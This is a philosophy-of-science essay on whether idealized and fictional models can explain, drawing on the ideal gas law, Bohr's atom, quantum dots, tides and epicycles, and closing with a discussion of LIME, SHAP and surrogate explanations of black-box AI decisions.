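The ideal gas model fits this account well. The model wrongly treats molecules as points, but its law is nearly right about how the pressure of a thin gas depends on temperature and volume. The account can also distinguish the thin gas from the hot litre in which two errors cancel. For that litre, the law gives almost exactly the right pressure but is slightly wrong about how the pressure depends on temperature. If we heat the litre by another 100 kelvin, the pressure rises by 8.7 bar according to the van der Waals equation,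 but by only 8.3 bar according to the ideal gas law.

However, the line between ontology and dependence is not always clear. Pressure depends partly on the size of the molecules, as the van der Waals equation shows. In a thin gas, their size makes too little difference to matter, but if Woodward relies on that, he needs something like Strevens's point as well as indifference to ontology.

Woodward also denies that we can infer that an explanation is true from how well it would explain things. If two variables are correlated, the simplest explanation may be that one causes the other, but no careful researcher would accept that without ruling out a common cause. He thinks scientists need independent evidence that a dependence is real before they can claim that it explains anything. This gives the truth requirement some practical force, because an attractive story doesn't count as an explanation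 without such evidence.

### True by luck

Spagnesi thinks that Pincock, Lawler and Rice share the idea that scientists use false models to derive true information. He accepts this but argues that deriving true information isn't enough for understanding. He describes a community that explains human behaviour with an astrological model. By luck, its explanations for some group of people are all true and correctly identify what their behaviour depended on. The community has derived the sort of information that a good model provides, but Spagnesi denies that it understands why those people acted as they did. He compares the community to someone who asks what caused a house fire and gets the right answer from a partygoer who is dressed as a fireman and is only guessing.

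The example shows that someone can have a true explanation and still lack understanding. Because the explanations in it are true, it doesn't refute the claim that explanations must be true.

Spagnesi proposes that scientists should use a model as a *norm*, meaning a standard with which they systematically compare real cases. For gases, the comparison uses the *compression factor*,

Z = PV / nRT,

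which is exactly 1 for an ideal gas. For carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, the van der Waals figures give a Z of about 0.996 in the large container and 0.90 in the small one. A value below 1 indicates that attraction between the molecules is reducing the pressure, and a value above 1 indicates that their size is raising it. On this account, the point-particle assumption needn't resemble anything real. It helps to define a standard, and scientists learn from how far real gases depart from it.

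Systematic comparison would expose the coincidence in the hot litre, since Z is close to 1 at that temperature but moves away from 1 as the gas cools. It would presumably expose the astrological model too, once people tried it on others. But Spagnesi concedes that if astrology passed such a comparison, it would count as a successful model. That suggests that the comparison rules out luck, and that calling the model a norm matters less. He rejects Pincock's solution because it justifies derived truths with further derived truths, which he thinks leads to a regress. This objection seems hasty, because a physicist who has derived the ideal gas law from the virial expansion knows why the simple model works for thin gases, and the astrologers have nothing comparable.

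### What a truth requirement leaves unexplained

In her 2026 paper, Potochnik accepts that philosophers can keep a truth requirement if they want to. She argues that they shouldn't want to, because it leaves three features of science unexplained:

- *Idealized explanations persist.* Physicists go on using the ideal gas law when they have more realistic treatments. Evolutionary ecologists use game theory, which assumes that strategies spread in proportion to their success, although they also have models with realistic genetics.
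- *Several explanations coexist.* One biologist explains cooperation by its benefits and another by the genetics of the population, and nobody is in a hurry to merge the two accounts.
- *Explanations reflect what investigators care about.* After a wildfire in North America, mountain bluebirds move in early, and the more aggressive western bluebirds later displace them. Researchers might ask why western bluebirds are more aggressive, why only some of them colonize new areas, or whether the species interbreed. Each question calls for different idealizations.

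In her own view, a falsehood can reveal a pattern by removing details that would hide it. Game theory shows how cooperation can benefit both bacteria and governments. If biologists replaced its assumption about how strategies spread with the actual genetics of some bacterium, their account would be more accurate but would no longer cover governments.

The persistence of idealized explanations is the hardest of these for defenders of truth. Strevens has a good answer, because he thinks the idealized version better shows what doesn't matter. Spagnesi has one too, since a standard is useful even if nothing meets it. Sullivan and Khalifa can say that scientists keep idealizations for convenience, and Pincock and Lawler can say much the same. It is less clear what quasi-factivists or Woodward should say. If approximate truth is good, more accuracy looks better, and Woodward counts a theory as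 more informative if it gives more accurate details about the same dependence. Quasi-factivists and Woodward would also need to appeal to convenience.

Coexistence is easier to accommodate because one event can have many true explanations. One true explanation of a crash can cite the road and another the driver. But the assumptions of coexisting models often contradict each other. Molecules have no size in the ideal gas model and some size in the van der Waals equation. Pincock and Lawler avoid the contradiction by leaving these assumptions out of the explanation. Quasi-factivists can avoid it only if they do the same or treat the assumptions as peripheral.

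The defences can all accommodate the influence of investigators' interests without much difficulty. The bluebird researchers choose which question to ask, and the birds' behaviour determines which answers are true. Strevens can add that whether a factor makes a difference depends on which fact the researchers want to explain.

Potochnik might reply that in all these answers something other than truth determines which explanations scientists give. She would be right, but this is a weak objection to a truth requirement. A court requires witnesses to tell the truth. That requirement doesn't explain why the court calls several witnesses, or why the lawyers ask about some things and not others, but that is no reason to drop it. Her argument is much stronger against the view that scientists should always make their explanations as true as possible.

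Potochnik also objects to Lawler's and Pincock's view that idealizations merely set the stage. Game theorists have to assume something about how strategies spread, and she thinks their false assumption is informative because people can learn from it that the real system of inheritance doesn't stop the pattern from appearing. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks the assumption has no content. But the information she describes is true, so Strevens could agree with nearly all of it.

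### Information and usability

Saatsi distinguishes two dimensions of explanatory power. The *factive* dimension is how much true explanatory information an explanation contains, which he measures by the "what if things had been different?" questions it answers correctly. The *pragmatic* dimension is how well people can use that information to understand something. A false assumption can reduce the true information in an explanation while making the rest much easier to use.

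He illustrates this with an example from Hilary Putnam. A square peg with sides of 1 inch won't go through a round hole 1 inch across, because the peg measures about 1.41 inches from corner to corner. A complete description of every particle in the peg and the board would contain the same information about what would happen if the peg were smaller or the hole wider, but nobody could find it among the irrelevant details.

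Rainbows are a more serious case. A wave theory derived from Maxwell's equations answers every question about an ideal rainbow made by perfectly spherical drops, but the answers are hard to see in the mathematics. Physicists therefore also use an approximate method based on light rays, even though it conflicts with the wave theory. Herch Nussenzveig, who did most to develop the method, quotes Eugene Wigner as saying he was pleased that a computer understood a problem but wanted to understand it too.

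Saatsi's distinction resolves much of the dispute. Potochnik says that some accuracy requirement is "undoubtedly necessary", and her opponents admit that idealizations make patterns easier to grasp. Everyone could agree that the assumption that molecules are points adds nothing to the true information in the ideal gas model but makes that information much easier to use. They disagree about what to call that benefit. Potochnik calls it epistemic, because understanding is an epistemic success. Sullivan and Khalifa call it convenience. Saatsi counts it as explanatory power, but only of the pragmatic kind.

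This disagreement is only partly about words, because it also depends on whether an explanation must be able to produce understanding. Potochnik says it must, so for her anything that helps people understand can improve the explanation itself. A defender of the ontic conception will say that such help improves only the presentation.

Strevens is hard to place on either side, because he defends the truth requirement but may value the falsehood in an idealization more than Potochnik does. Suppose that a being with unlimited powers of calculation wanted to explain the pressure in the large container. It would find the virial expansion as easy to use as the ideal gas law, so on Saatsi's account it would gain nothing by pretending that the molecules were points. Potochnik should probably agree, since she values idealizations for meeting human needs. Strevens, however, thinks that an explanation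 that flags the irrelevant factors is better than one that describes them accurately, and he doesn't base this on human limitations.

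## Whether fictions can explain

A physicist who treats molecules as points is wrong about their size, but molecules do exist. Some models, such as Bohr's model of the atom with its fixed electron orbits, contain things that don't exist. In *Explanatory Fictions*, Bokulich (2009) argues that such models can sometimes explain.

*Do fictions explain?* (Nguyen 2020) adopts her distinction between distorting a feature that a system has and adding a kind of feature that it doesn't have. Newton's gravitational force is an added feature, and so a fiction, because according to general relativity gravity is the curvature of spacetime, and no force pulls on the sea to make the tides. The line isn't sharp, since a point molecule could count as either a badly described molecule or a new kind of object. But clear fictions are harder than distortions to reconcile with the view that explanations must be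 true. Strevens can say that physicists set the size of molecules to zero to indicate that size makes no difference, but he can't give the same account of Bohr's orbits, because Bohr derived his results from them.

The philosopher Hans Vaihinger argued in *The Philosophy of 'As If'* (1911) that science is full of fictions. He thought that a scientific fiction departs from reality but serves some purpose, and that scientists know it is a fiction and will eventually eliminate it. He would have called phlogiston a hypothesis rather than a fiction, because the chemists who used it believed in it.

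He denied that fictions could explain anything. A hypothesis might, he said, but a fiction gives people "only an illusion of understanding". That seems reasonable, since something that doesn't exist can't have caused anything. Bokulich (2016), in *Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth*, accepts most of his description of fictions but thinks that they can explain. She also denies that scientists must eventually eliminate fictions. Light rays, for instance, may be useful enough to keep for good.

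### Energies from imaginary orbits

Bohr's calculation shows how much a fiction can get right. It applies to a single electron of charge −e and mass m, moving around a nucleus of charge Ze, where Z is 1 for hydrogen:

1. The electric attraction holds the electron on a circle of radius r at speed v, so CZe²/r² = mv²/r, where C is the constant in the law of electric attraction.
2. Only certain orbits are possible, namely those with mvr = nħ, where n is 1, 2, 3 and so on, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π.
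3. These two equations fix the radius of each orbit at r = n²ħ²/(CZme²).
4. The electron's energy of motion plus its electrical energy is −CZe²/2r. Putting in the radius gives

Eₙ = −13.6 Z²/n² electronvolts.

For hydrogen, the second and third energies are −3.40 and −1.51 electronvolts. An electron that drops from the third orbit to the second therefore gives off 1.89 electronvolts as light. This light has a wavelength of 1240/1.89 ≈ 656 nanometres and is the bright red line in hydrogen's spectrum.

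If the nucleus has a charge of two, as in a helium atom that has lost one electron, every energy is four times as large. The same drop then gives off an ultraviolet photon of 7.56 electronvolts, with a wavelength of about 164 nanometres. These figures are also very nearly right.

Modern quantum mechanics gives the same formula for the energies but replaces the orbit with a wavefunction spread out around the nucleus. In the lowest state, the electron has no orbital angular momentum, whereas Bohr gave it one unit. So the model correctly predicts how the energies depend on the charge of the nucleus, but it describes the electron's behavior incorrectly.

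### Bokulich's conditions

Bokulich set out her account in several works from 2008 onwards. For a model to explain something, she requires that:

- the explanation refers essentially to the model;
- the model and the real system share, in the relevant respects, a pattern of counterfactual dependence; and
- there is a justification for using the model, which specifies where it applies and shows that the phenomenon falls within that domain.

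The justification can come from a broader theory or from experiments.

Bohr's model meets these conditions. We can't derive its energy levels without some model of the atom, and the result for ionized helium correctly describes what would happen if the nucleus had twice the charge. Quantum mechanics justifies the model by yielding the same formula for any atom with one electron. It also limits the model's domain, because the formula fails for ordinary helium, whose two electrons repel each other. Bokulich concludes that the model does explain hydrogen's visible lines, though perhaps less deeply than quantum mechanics does. Van Fraassen could say only that the lines have an explanation *in* Bohr's theory.

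### Electrons in strong fields and quantum dots

The Bohr atom is mostly of historical interest, but physicists still use classical orbits to study quantum systems. Zorzato (2023), in *Fiction and Reality*, describes one of Bokulich's main cases, the *Rydberg atom*. Its outermost electron has almost enough energy to escape, and the atom is enormous by atomic standards.

In experiments that began in the late 1960s, physicists shone light on barium atoms and recorded which energies the atoms absorbed. The absorption peaks stopped, as expected, at the energy that frees the electron. But in a very strong magnetic field, the peaks continued beyond that energy. In the mid-1980s, a group in Bielefeld found similar peaks in hydrogen, in an apparently irregular pattern. The group turned its graph of energies into a graph of times using a *Fourier transform*, which breaks a complicated pattern into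 regular ripples. The times matched how long a classical electron would take to leave the nucleus, travel around a closed path in the field and return.

To account for this match, physicists developed a theory that combines the classical paths with quantum waves that travel along them and interfere. A path that takes a time T produces a ripple in the spectrum whose peaks are h/T apart, where h is Planck's constant. If T is 4 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), the peaks are about 0.001 electronvolts apart, and a path that takes twice as long produces peaks half as far apart. In the late 1990s, another group reversed the procedure and reconstructed the orbits from the spectrum of lithium atoms in an electric field, but nobody concluded that the electrons really followed those orbits.

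Bokulich's other main case is the *quantum dot*, a tiny piece of semiconductor that confines electrons to a flat area. If physicists connect it weakly to wires and vary the voltage, its conductance shows a series of peaks of different heights. A classical electron bouncing around inside an irregular dot would nearly always follow a chaotic path, but a few paths repeat exactly. The pattern of the peaks depends on the repeating paths that pass near the wires. When an electron's wavefunction interferes constructively along such a path, it is stronger near the wires, so current flows more easily.

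Physicists could instead solve the quantum equations for each dot, but they would have to repeat the work whenever the dot or the magnetic field changed. With the orbits, they can see roughly what a change will do. Bokulich therefore claims that the orbits explain some of these phenomena better than a full quantum calculation does.

### Why not epicycles?

Gordon Belot and Lina Jansson objected in 2010 that an account this generous might also count Ptolemy's astronomy as explanatory. In Ptolemy's system, Mars moves around a small circle, the *epicycle*, whose centre moves around the Earth on a much larger circle. This reproduces the way Mars sometimes appears to go backwards. An astronomer can use the system to predict planetary positions for any date and place, so it seems to provide plenty of counterfactual information.

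Bokulich (2012), in *Distinguishing Explanatory from Nonexplanatory Fictions*, replies that epicycles are not explanatory, although they are no more fictional than the electron's orbits. According to King (2014), in *Idealization and Structural Explanation in Physics*, Bokulich excludes epicycles by requiring that a model be justified. Current science must treat the model's contents as relevant, the model must apply to the case, and there must be a way to translate statements about the model into truths about the real system. Bokulich thinks that classical orbits capture real features of an electron's wavefunction, but that epicycles don't adequately represent the structure of the solar system.

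This is less clear than it sounds, because we can translate some statements about epicycles too. Ptolemy gave Mars an epicycle with a radius of 39.5 units and a large circle with a radius of 60, a ratio of about 0.66. The Earth's orbit is also about 0.66 times the size of Mars's orbit. The ratios match because we watch Mars from a moving Earth, so its apparent motion combines its own motion with the Earth's, and the epicycle reproduces the Earth's part.

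The epicycles do worse when we ask what they imply about changes. If the Earth took two years to go around the Sun, the backward loops of all the outer planets would change together, because the Earth's motion causes all of them. In Ptolemy's system, each planet has its own epicycle. He matched the timing of them all to the Sun's motion, but nothing in the system requires this, so it gives no reason to expect them to change together. This suggests that Bokulich could use the epicycles' pattern of dependence to exclude them, at least as an explanation of the backward motion.

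King considers a similar argument and concludes that comparing patterns of dependence would exclude Bokulich's favourite models along with Ptolemy's. We can't count the what-if questions a model answers, since a continuous orbit gives answers about infinitely many positions, but we can compare what two models cover. This comparison favours Copernicus's system, which covers almost everything that Ptolemy's does and more, such as the phases of Venus. It also favours quantum mechanics over the classical orbits, because quantum mechanics covers their results and applies to many systems where they fail. Bokulich's account must therefore rely almost entirely on the justification to separate models that explain from those that don't, and the justification depends largely on what scientists currently accept. King thinks a philosophical account should give independent criteria for assessing explanations,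 not just report which ones scientists approve of.

This is a serious problem for the claim that the orbits give *better* explanations, at least if we count everything that follows from quantum mechanics in principle, but it is less serious if we count only what physicists can work out. It also doesn't show that the orbits fail to explain, because a less informative explanation may still be an explanation. We can ask whether a model is right about the dependence at issue without ranking it against a better theory.

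### Independence and interventions

Schindler (2013), in *Explanatory fictions*, finds a tension between Bokulich's demand that fictional models be justified and her claim that they explain independently. He argues, in a passage Zorzato quotes, that a fiction doesn't explain if nothing justifies it, but that if quantum mechanics justifies it, the explanation seems to come from quantum mechanics, and the fiction is just a convenient way to calculate.

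Nguyen sides with Bokulich here. He thinks the theory alone couldn't give the model's explanation, even though people need the theory to interpret the model. We can compare the model to a hiker's map, which is reliable because surveyors measured the ground. The hiker can use the map to find which valley leads home, but she couldn't find this out from the surveyors' table of measurements. In this sense a fiction can be independent of the theory. But the map contains no true information about the ground that the measurements don't support, and similarly the orbits give us no true information about the dot that goes beyond quantum mechanics. This is a weaker kind of independence, and someone who thinks explanations must be true can accept it.

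Schindler also questions Bokulich's use of Woodward's what-if questions without his requirement of interventions, which she dropped to allow for explanations that don't cite causes. She could hardly have kept the requirement for the orbits, since nobody can intervene on something that doesn't exist.

But Woodward's account needed interventions to distinguish explaining from predicting. A barometer reading helps predict a storm because both depend on the air pressure. If someone moves the needle by hand, though, the weather stays the same, so the reading doesn't explain the storm. Without this test, Bokulich has to rely on current science to say that barometers are irrelevant to storms.

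The worry applies to the quantum dot. Its shape determines both which classical paths repeat and how the wavefunction interferes, so the paths might be related to the conductance as a barometer is to a storm. We can't check by changing a path while leaving the shape and the fields alone, because together they fix the path mathematically. Physicists can change the shape or the magnetic field and see what happens to the peaks. This is a proper intervention, but it shows that the conductance depends on the shape and the field, not that it depends on a path. Schindler concludes that the account is unworkable as it stands. That seems right if the paths are taken as causes, but they might still help people see how the conductance depends on real things.

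### Does the false part explain?

In her 2016 paper, Bokulich traces the remaining resistance to fictions to the ontic conception, on which explanations are causes and mechanisms in the world. If that is right, a fiction can't be an explanation. She replies that defenders of this conception also speak of explanations as achievements and as good or bad, which makes no sense if explanations are the causes and mechanisms themselves. In her view, explanations are representations, and a false representation can explain if it reliably leads people to truths about what depends on what.

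Her main example is the tides. The Moon's effect on the sea is proportional to its mass and inversely proportional to the cube of its distance, and the same goes for the Sun. The Sun is 27 million times as massive as the Moon but 389 times as far away, so its effect is

27,000,000 / 389³ ≈ 0.46

of the Moon's. At new and full moon the two effects add up to 1.46. When the Sun and Moon are at right angles in the sky, they partly cancel, which leaves 0.54. This explains why the range between high and low tide varies over the month, by a factor of about 2.7 in the simplest model. (Coastlines and the depth of the sea complicate this a great deal.)

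Oceanographers explain tides with Newton's gravitational force. Bokulich searched the *Journal of Physical Oceanography* and found no article on tides that mentioned general relativity. It would be absurd to say that no oceanographer has ever explained a tide. She allows, however, that if someone asks what gravity *is*, a fiction such as Newton's force is not an adequate answer.

The example is a good one, but the ontic conception isn't the only reason to resist fictions. Hempel thought that explanations consisted of sentences, and he still required the sentences to be true. Nguyen also defends an accuracy requirement without relying on the ontic conception. He distinguishes two questions that someone might ask about the tides:

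- *Why does the tidal range vary over the month?* Because it depends on the positions and masses of the Sun, Moon and Earth. The Newtonian model represents these accurately, and also how the range would change if they were different. The force is needed to build the model but isn't part of this answer.
- *Why does the range depend on those positions and masses?* Here the model seems to cite the force, which doesn't exist.

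Nguyen thinks anyone who says that the model explains the dependence itself faces a dilemma. If we read the model's answer literally, it is false and doesn't explain the dependence. If we read it as physicists now do, it means something like "because of spacetime curvature, whose effects here are close to those of a Newtonian force", which does explain the dependence but is true. He compares this with a caricature that gives a man a huge nose to show that he is nosy. The drawing doesn't misrepresent the man's nose, because it isn't about his nose.

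On this view, a model's explanatory power can change even if the model doesn't. Nguyen accepts that if physicists had learned there was no Newtonian force but hadn't yet discovered general relativity, they couldn't have used the model to explain why the tides depend on the Moon. It would still have explained the tides. Whether the model provides the deeper explanation therefore depends on what people know, which Hempel and Oppenheim wanted to avoid. Nguyen could reply that the new theory changes what physicists use the model to say, so it isn't the same explanation.

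Brandelet (2023), in *Can fiction and veritism go hand in hand?*, also tries to reconcile fiction with factivism. He adopts the view that using a model is like playing a game of make-believe. A physicist imagines a pendulum with a weight the size of a point and a string with no mass, and works out what would be true of it. For small swings, its period is proportional to the square root of its length, so making it 21 per cent longer makes each swing take 10 per cent longer. This is also nearly true of a real pendulum. Brandelet requires the model's counterfactual structure, but not its contents, to correspond to the real system, and accepts that this limits what a model can explain. His position is close to Pincock's view that only true propositions belong to an explanation. Zorzato reaches a similar conclusion by holding that a fictional model can partially represent a real system at a suitable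 level of abstraction.

These proposals work very well for Bohr's atom and the tides, because we can state the dependence without mentioning the fiction. The energies vary with the square of the nuclear charge, and the tides vary with the positions of the Sun and Moon. The orbits are harder to leave out in the strong-field experiments, since the spacing of the peaks is h/T, where T is the time a classical electron would take to complete its orbit. But we can truthfully describe what a classical electron *would* do in that field without believing that there is one, so the explanation can mention an imaginary electron without including anything false.

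So the fiction helps physicists find and use true information about dependence, and that information provides the explanation. Bokulich could accept much of this, since she too requires an explanation to give people true information. She would add that physicists might never have noticed the pattern without the orbits. That is a good reason to keep using the orbits, but whether it makes them explanatory depends, as with idealizations, on whether an explanation has to produce understanding.

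### When a model shows only how something could happen

Some models offer only a *how-possibly explanation*, an account of how something could have come about that doesn't claim it did. Bokulich (2017), in *Models and explanation*, asks how to distinguish these models from ones that explain how something actually happens. This matters because people can easily confuse the two. In Braverman and colleagues' survey, participants were about as willing to call an account an explanation when it was possibly accurate as when it was accurate.

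In 1861 and 1862, James Clerk Maxwell described a model of electricity and magnetism made of spinning vortices with small wheels between them, and claimed only that this imaginary system could imitate the phenomena. While working with it, he discovered that electromagnetic waves travel at the speed of light, and concluded that light is such a wave. Bokulich uses this case to argue that a fiction can lead to genuine understanding. But a model can lead someone to a truth without explaining it, and Maxwell's vortices don't explain why light is electromagnetic. At most they showed that a mechanical system *could* behave this way, which would be informative to anyone who thought it impossible.

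It helps to assess a fictional model's mechanism separately from the dependence it describes. Bohr's 1913 model of the atom offered a possible mechanism for hydrogen's spectrum. Physicists have since ruled that mechanism out, so the model no longer describes even a possible way the light is produced. But it correctly describes how the energies depend on the nuclear charge, as experiments and quantum mechanics have confirmed.

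A model may also leave the dependence unconfirmed. Suppose a physicist measures the peaks of a new kind of quantum dot and finds a classical orbit whose period fits their spacing. A chaotic dot has infinitely many repeating orbits, so it isn't very surprising that one fits. If existing theory doesn't cover such dots, and nobody has varied the shape or the magnetic field, she has only a how-possibly explanation. She could test it by calculating how a stronger field would change the orbit's period and checking whether the spacing of the peaks changes to match.

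## Simplified explanations of AI decisions

Physicists who use classical orbits to explain the current through a quantum dot are describing one system in terms of a simpler one that works differently. Engineers do much the same when they explain the output of an AI system. A bank, for instance, may use a program that has learned from past loans to predict how likely applicants are to repay. If the program is a deep neural network, it turns each application into a score through millions of small calculations, using numbers chosen by a training procedure rather than a programmer. Such a program is a *black box*, because the bank's engineers can read all those numbers and still have nothing useful to tell someone whose application failed.

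A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a black box's output that people get afterwards from a separate method, without changing the program. One of the best-known methods is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. As Páez explains in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), it changes the input and records what happens to the output, without looking at the calculation in between. Roughly, it has four steps:

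1. Make many slightly altered copies of the application that needs explaining.
2. Run the black box on each copy and record the score.
3. Fit a simple formula to these scores, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, and count the copies closest to the original most heavily.
4. Report the inputs with the largest weights as the ones that mattered.

The formula is a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that imitates the complex one and helps explain it. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the system computed.

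According to *SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024), methods that rank inputs by importance remain the most influential. They include LIME, SHAP (which divides the score among the inputs using a rule from game theory) and *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The main alternative is the *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision.

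### A bank that multiplies two numbers

Suppose a bank's program multiplies x, an applicant's income in tens of thousands of dollars, by y, her years in her current job. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 3.3. Ana earns $30,000 and has been in her job for a year, so she scores 3 and the bank turns her down. No real bank's program is this simple, but because we know the exact rule here, we can compare a surrogate with it.

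At Ana's position, (3, 1), each extra unit of x adds 1 to the score and each extra unit of y adds 3. The best linear surrogate near her is therefore

3 + 1(x − 3) + 3(y − 1) = x + 3y − 3.

It does very well for someone similar to Ana and badly for someone who isn't:

| Applicant | True score, xy | Surrogate, x + 3y − 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $31,000, 1.1 years: (3.1, 1.1) | 3.41 | 3.40 |
| $60,000, 4 years: (6, 4) | 24 | 15 |

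The surrogate is always too low by (x − 3)(y − 1), which is 0.01 for the first applicant and 9 for the second. The error is zero for anyone who differs from Ana in only one input. The surrogate fails when both inputs change, because it adds their effects while the program multiplies them.

The weights can also mislead. They suggest that a year in the job matters three times as much as $10,000 of income, which is true for Ana. Someone who earns $10,000 and has been in her job for three years also scores 3, but the surrogate near her is 3x + y − 3, so for her $10,000 of income matters three times as much as a year in the job.

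### Must such explanations be wrong?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that people shouldn't use explained black boxes where a lot is at stake, as in medicine or bail hearings. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, claims that "explanations must be wrong", and argues for this in three steps:

1. A completely faithful explanation would be equal to the original model.
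2. Nobody would then need the original, because they could use the explanation.
3. So if people need both, the explanation isn't completely faithful, and for some inputs it may be wrong.

Rudin adds that a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent. If people can't tell which explanations are wrong, they can't trust any of them, so they can't trust the black box either.

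This argument works against a surrogate offered as a description of the whole program. "The bank computes x + 3y − 3" is false. But an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. It is true that Ana would have got the loan if she had been in her job for another 37 days, even though this leaves out nearly everything else about the program. The 10 per cent is also less alarming than it sounds, because the bank can run the program and the surrogate on the same application and see whether the scores agree.

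Rudin's other objection is stronger, because it applies even when the scores do agree. A surrogate can reproduce a program's outputs from different inputs. COMPAS is a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so a surrogate that uses race could fit well even if COMPAS uses only the other two. (This wouldn't show that COMPAS is fair, only that the surrogate is the wrong evidence about how it works.)

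Saliency maps have a related weakness. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog for which the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin would call the output of such methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

Rudin prefers to use a model that people can follow in the first place. For predicting arrests, a list of three rules about age and past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). That is a strong reason to use the three rules, but Rudin's solution doesn't help where no simple model is as accurate. Rudin has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed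 a complete black box, but grants that deep learning is much better at tasks such as recognizing images.

### Surrogates as idealized models

The philosopher Will Fleisher defends methods such as LIME by comparing them with idealized models in science. According to Sullivan, Fleisher argues that these methods simplify, show which inputs made a difference, and pick out one of the many causal patterns in the black box. The ideal gas law does the same for gases, despite its false assumption.

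The surrogate sets the interaction between income and job time to zero, just as the ideal gas law does with the interactions between molecules. This makes the score 0.3 per cent too low for the applicant most like Ana and 37.5 per cent too low for the one with four years in her job. Strevens would say that the surrogate correctly indicates that the interaction makes no difference for applicants similar to Ana.

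But not every convenient falsehood is a good idealization. Sullivan's example is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which assumed, to save computing time, that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres. Nitrogen from farms travelled much further in the model, so it overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later dropped the assumption. Sullivan says that Fleisher shows what LIME and similar methods aim to do, but doesn't test whether they do it. Sullivan therefore asks what an explanation is for, what kind of idealization it uses and why that kind is legitimate. Sullivan also asks whether the explanation passes an appropriate test and whether the people who receive it can tell that it is an idealization.

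Sullivan bases the test on Strevens's idea that an idealization may distort only what makes no difference, and suggests three ways to turn this idea into a rule. The *map* rule requires the surrogate to give the same output as the black box for every input. Ana's surrogate fails because it gives 15 instead of 24. Taken literally, the rule would also exclude the ideal gas law, which is off by 11 per cent for a litre of carbon dioxide. The rule is therefore fair only if it specifies a range of inputs.

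Under the *elimination* rule, we remove the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the decision stays the same. Ana's surrogate uses both inputs, so there is nothing to remove. For someone on the first day of a job, at (3, 0), the surrogate is 3y, which treats income as irrelevant. If we remove income, the score is still zero, so the explanation passes. But income is irrelevant only for people on their first day, which is why Sullivan says we would have to repeat this test for every decision.

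The *prob* rule requires only that one of the other rules hold with more than some chosen probability. How often that other rule holds depends heavily on who applies. Suppose the surrogate counts as right when it is within half a point. Among applicants spread evenly between $20,000 and $40,000 and between zero and two years, it is right about 85 per cent of the time. If they range up to $100,000 and ten years, that falls to about 9 per cent. A bank could therefore report either figure for the same surrogate.

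Real methods don't do especially well on these tests. Sullivan cites an experiment in which the best method reached only about 85 per cent agreement with the black box, and LIME often did worse. In another, Dylan Slack and colleagues produced LIME and SHAP explanations that hid the most important input. Sullivan knows of no experiment that directly tests elimination, but thinks such manipulation suggests that the methods don't reliably pass that test.

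The purpose of an explanation also matters. Ana may want to understand the decision, or she may want *recourse*, meaning something she can do to reverse it. "With an income of $33,000 you would have got the loan" is true of the program. But if Ana gets the extra $3,000 by changing jobs, her time in the job drops to zero and so does her score. She can ignore the connection between the two inputs if she only wants to understand the program, but not if she wants to act on the explanation. Advice can also hide the main reason for a refusal. If a program had turned Ana down mostly because she is a woman, it might still be true that paying off a debt would have helped.

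Sullivan concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations often fail as idealizations of this kind, and suggests using several methods together, much as chemists use incompatible models of bonding. Using several methods makes deception harder, because the attacks that Slack and colleagues designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP. But someone has to decide what to do when the methods conflict, and multiple explanations can confuse people.

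Fleisher's comparison with the ideal gas law answers the claim that a surrogate can't explain because it is false. But physicists know where the gas law fails, and can calculate by how much from the virial expansion. We also know that Ana's surrogate is off by (x − 3)(y − 1). Nobody has anything like this for a large neural network, so its users have to find out by trial how far they can trust a surrogate.

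### From the program to the world

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point out that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy". People easily mistake an answer to the first for an answer to the second, particularly when a program predicts well. Suppose the bank's scores predict perfectly who will repay, and someone tells Ana truthfully how the program works. It still doesn't follow that staying in a job makes people repay. Perhaps cautious people tend both to keep their jobs and to pay their debts. Then another 37 days would change the bank's decision without making Ana any more likely to repay.

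Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make this argument about science, where researchers often train a network on data and then explain the network in order to learn about the phenomenon. They say that a reliable model's predictions match the outcomes, and that a faithful explanation matches the model. Neither check compares the way the model works with the way the phenomenon works. They use three cases:

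- *The shortcut fails elsewhere.* Researchers trained networks to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps faithfully showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of an image. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers happened to predict the diagnosis. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.
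- *The shortcut works everywhere anyone can test.* Suppose that sick patients always lie differently on the table. A network that reads posture and one that reads the disease would then make identical predictions. Only a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture would distinguish them, and nobody can arrange that without already knowing what to vary.
- *There is no shortcut.* Two models can agree with the phenomenon on every input and still work differently inside.

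Ana's bank can illustrate the third case. One program multiplies her income by her time in the job. Another adds the logarithms of the two numbers and converts the result back. Both give the same score for any positive numbers, but faithful explanations of them would describe different processes. If some process in nature has the same inputs and outputs, we can't tell from the scores which program resembles it.

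This is convincing about mechanisms, but the third case proves less about counterfactual organization, which Oh and Jin also count as part of a phenomenon's structure. If "every input" includes the results of interventions, a model that always agrees with the phenomenon is right about what would happen if things were different. On Woodward's account, that already makes the model explanatory, just as Bohr's formula is explanatory without the orbits. The main difficulty is that training data seldom contain interventions. Without them, a network could be like a barometer, which helps predict storms but doesn't explain them.

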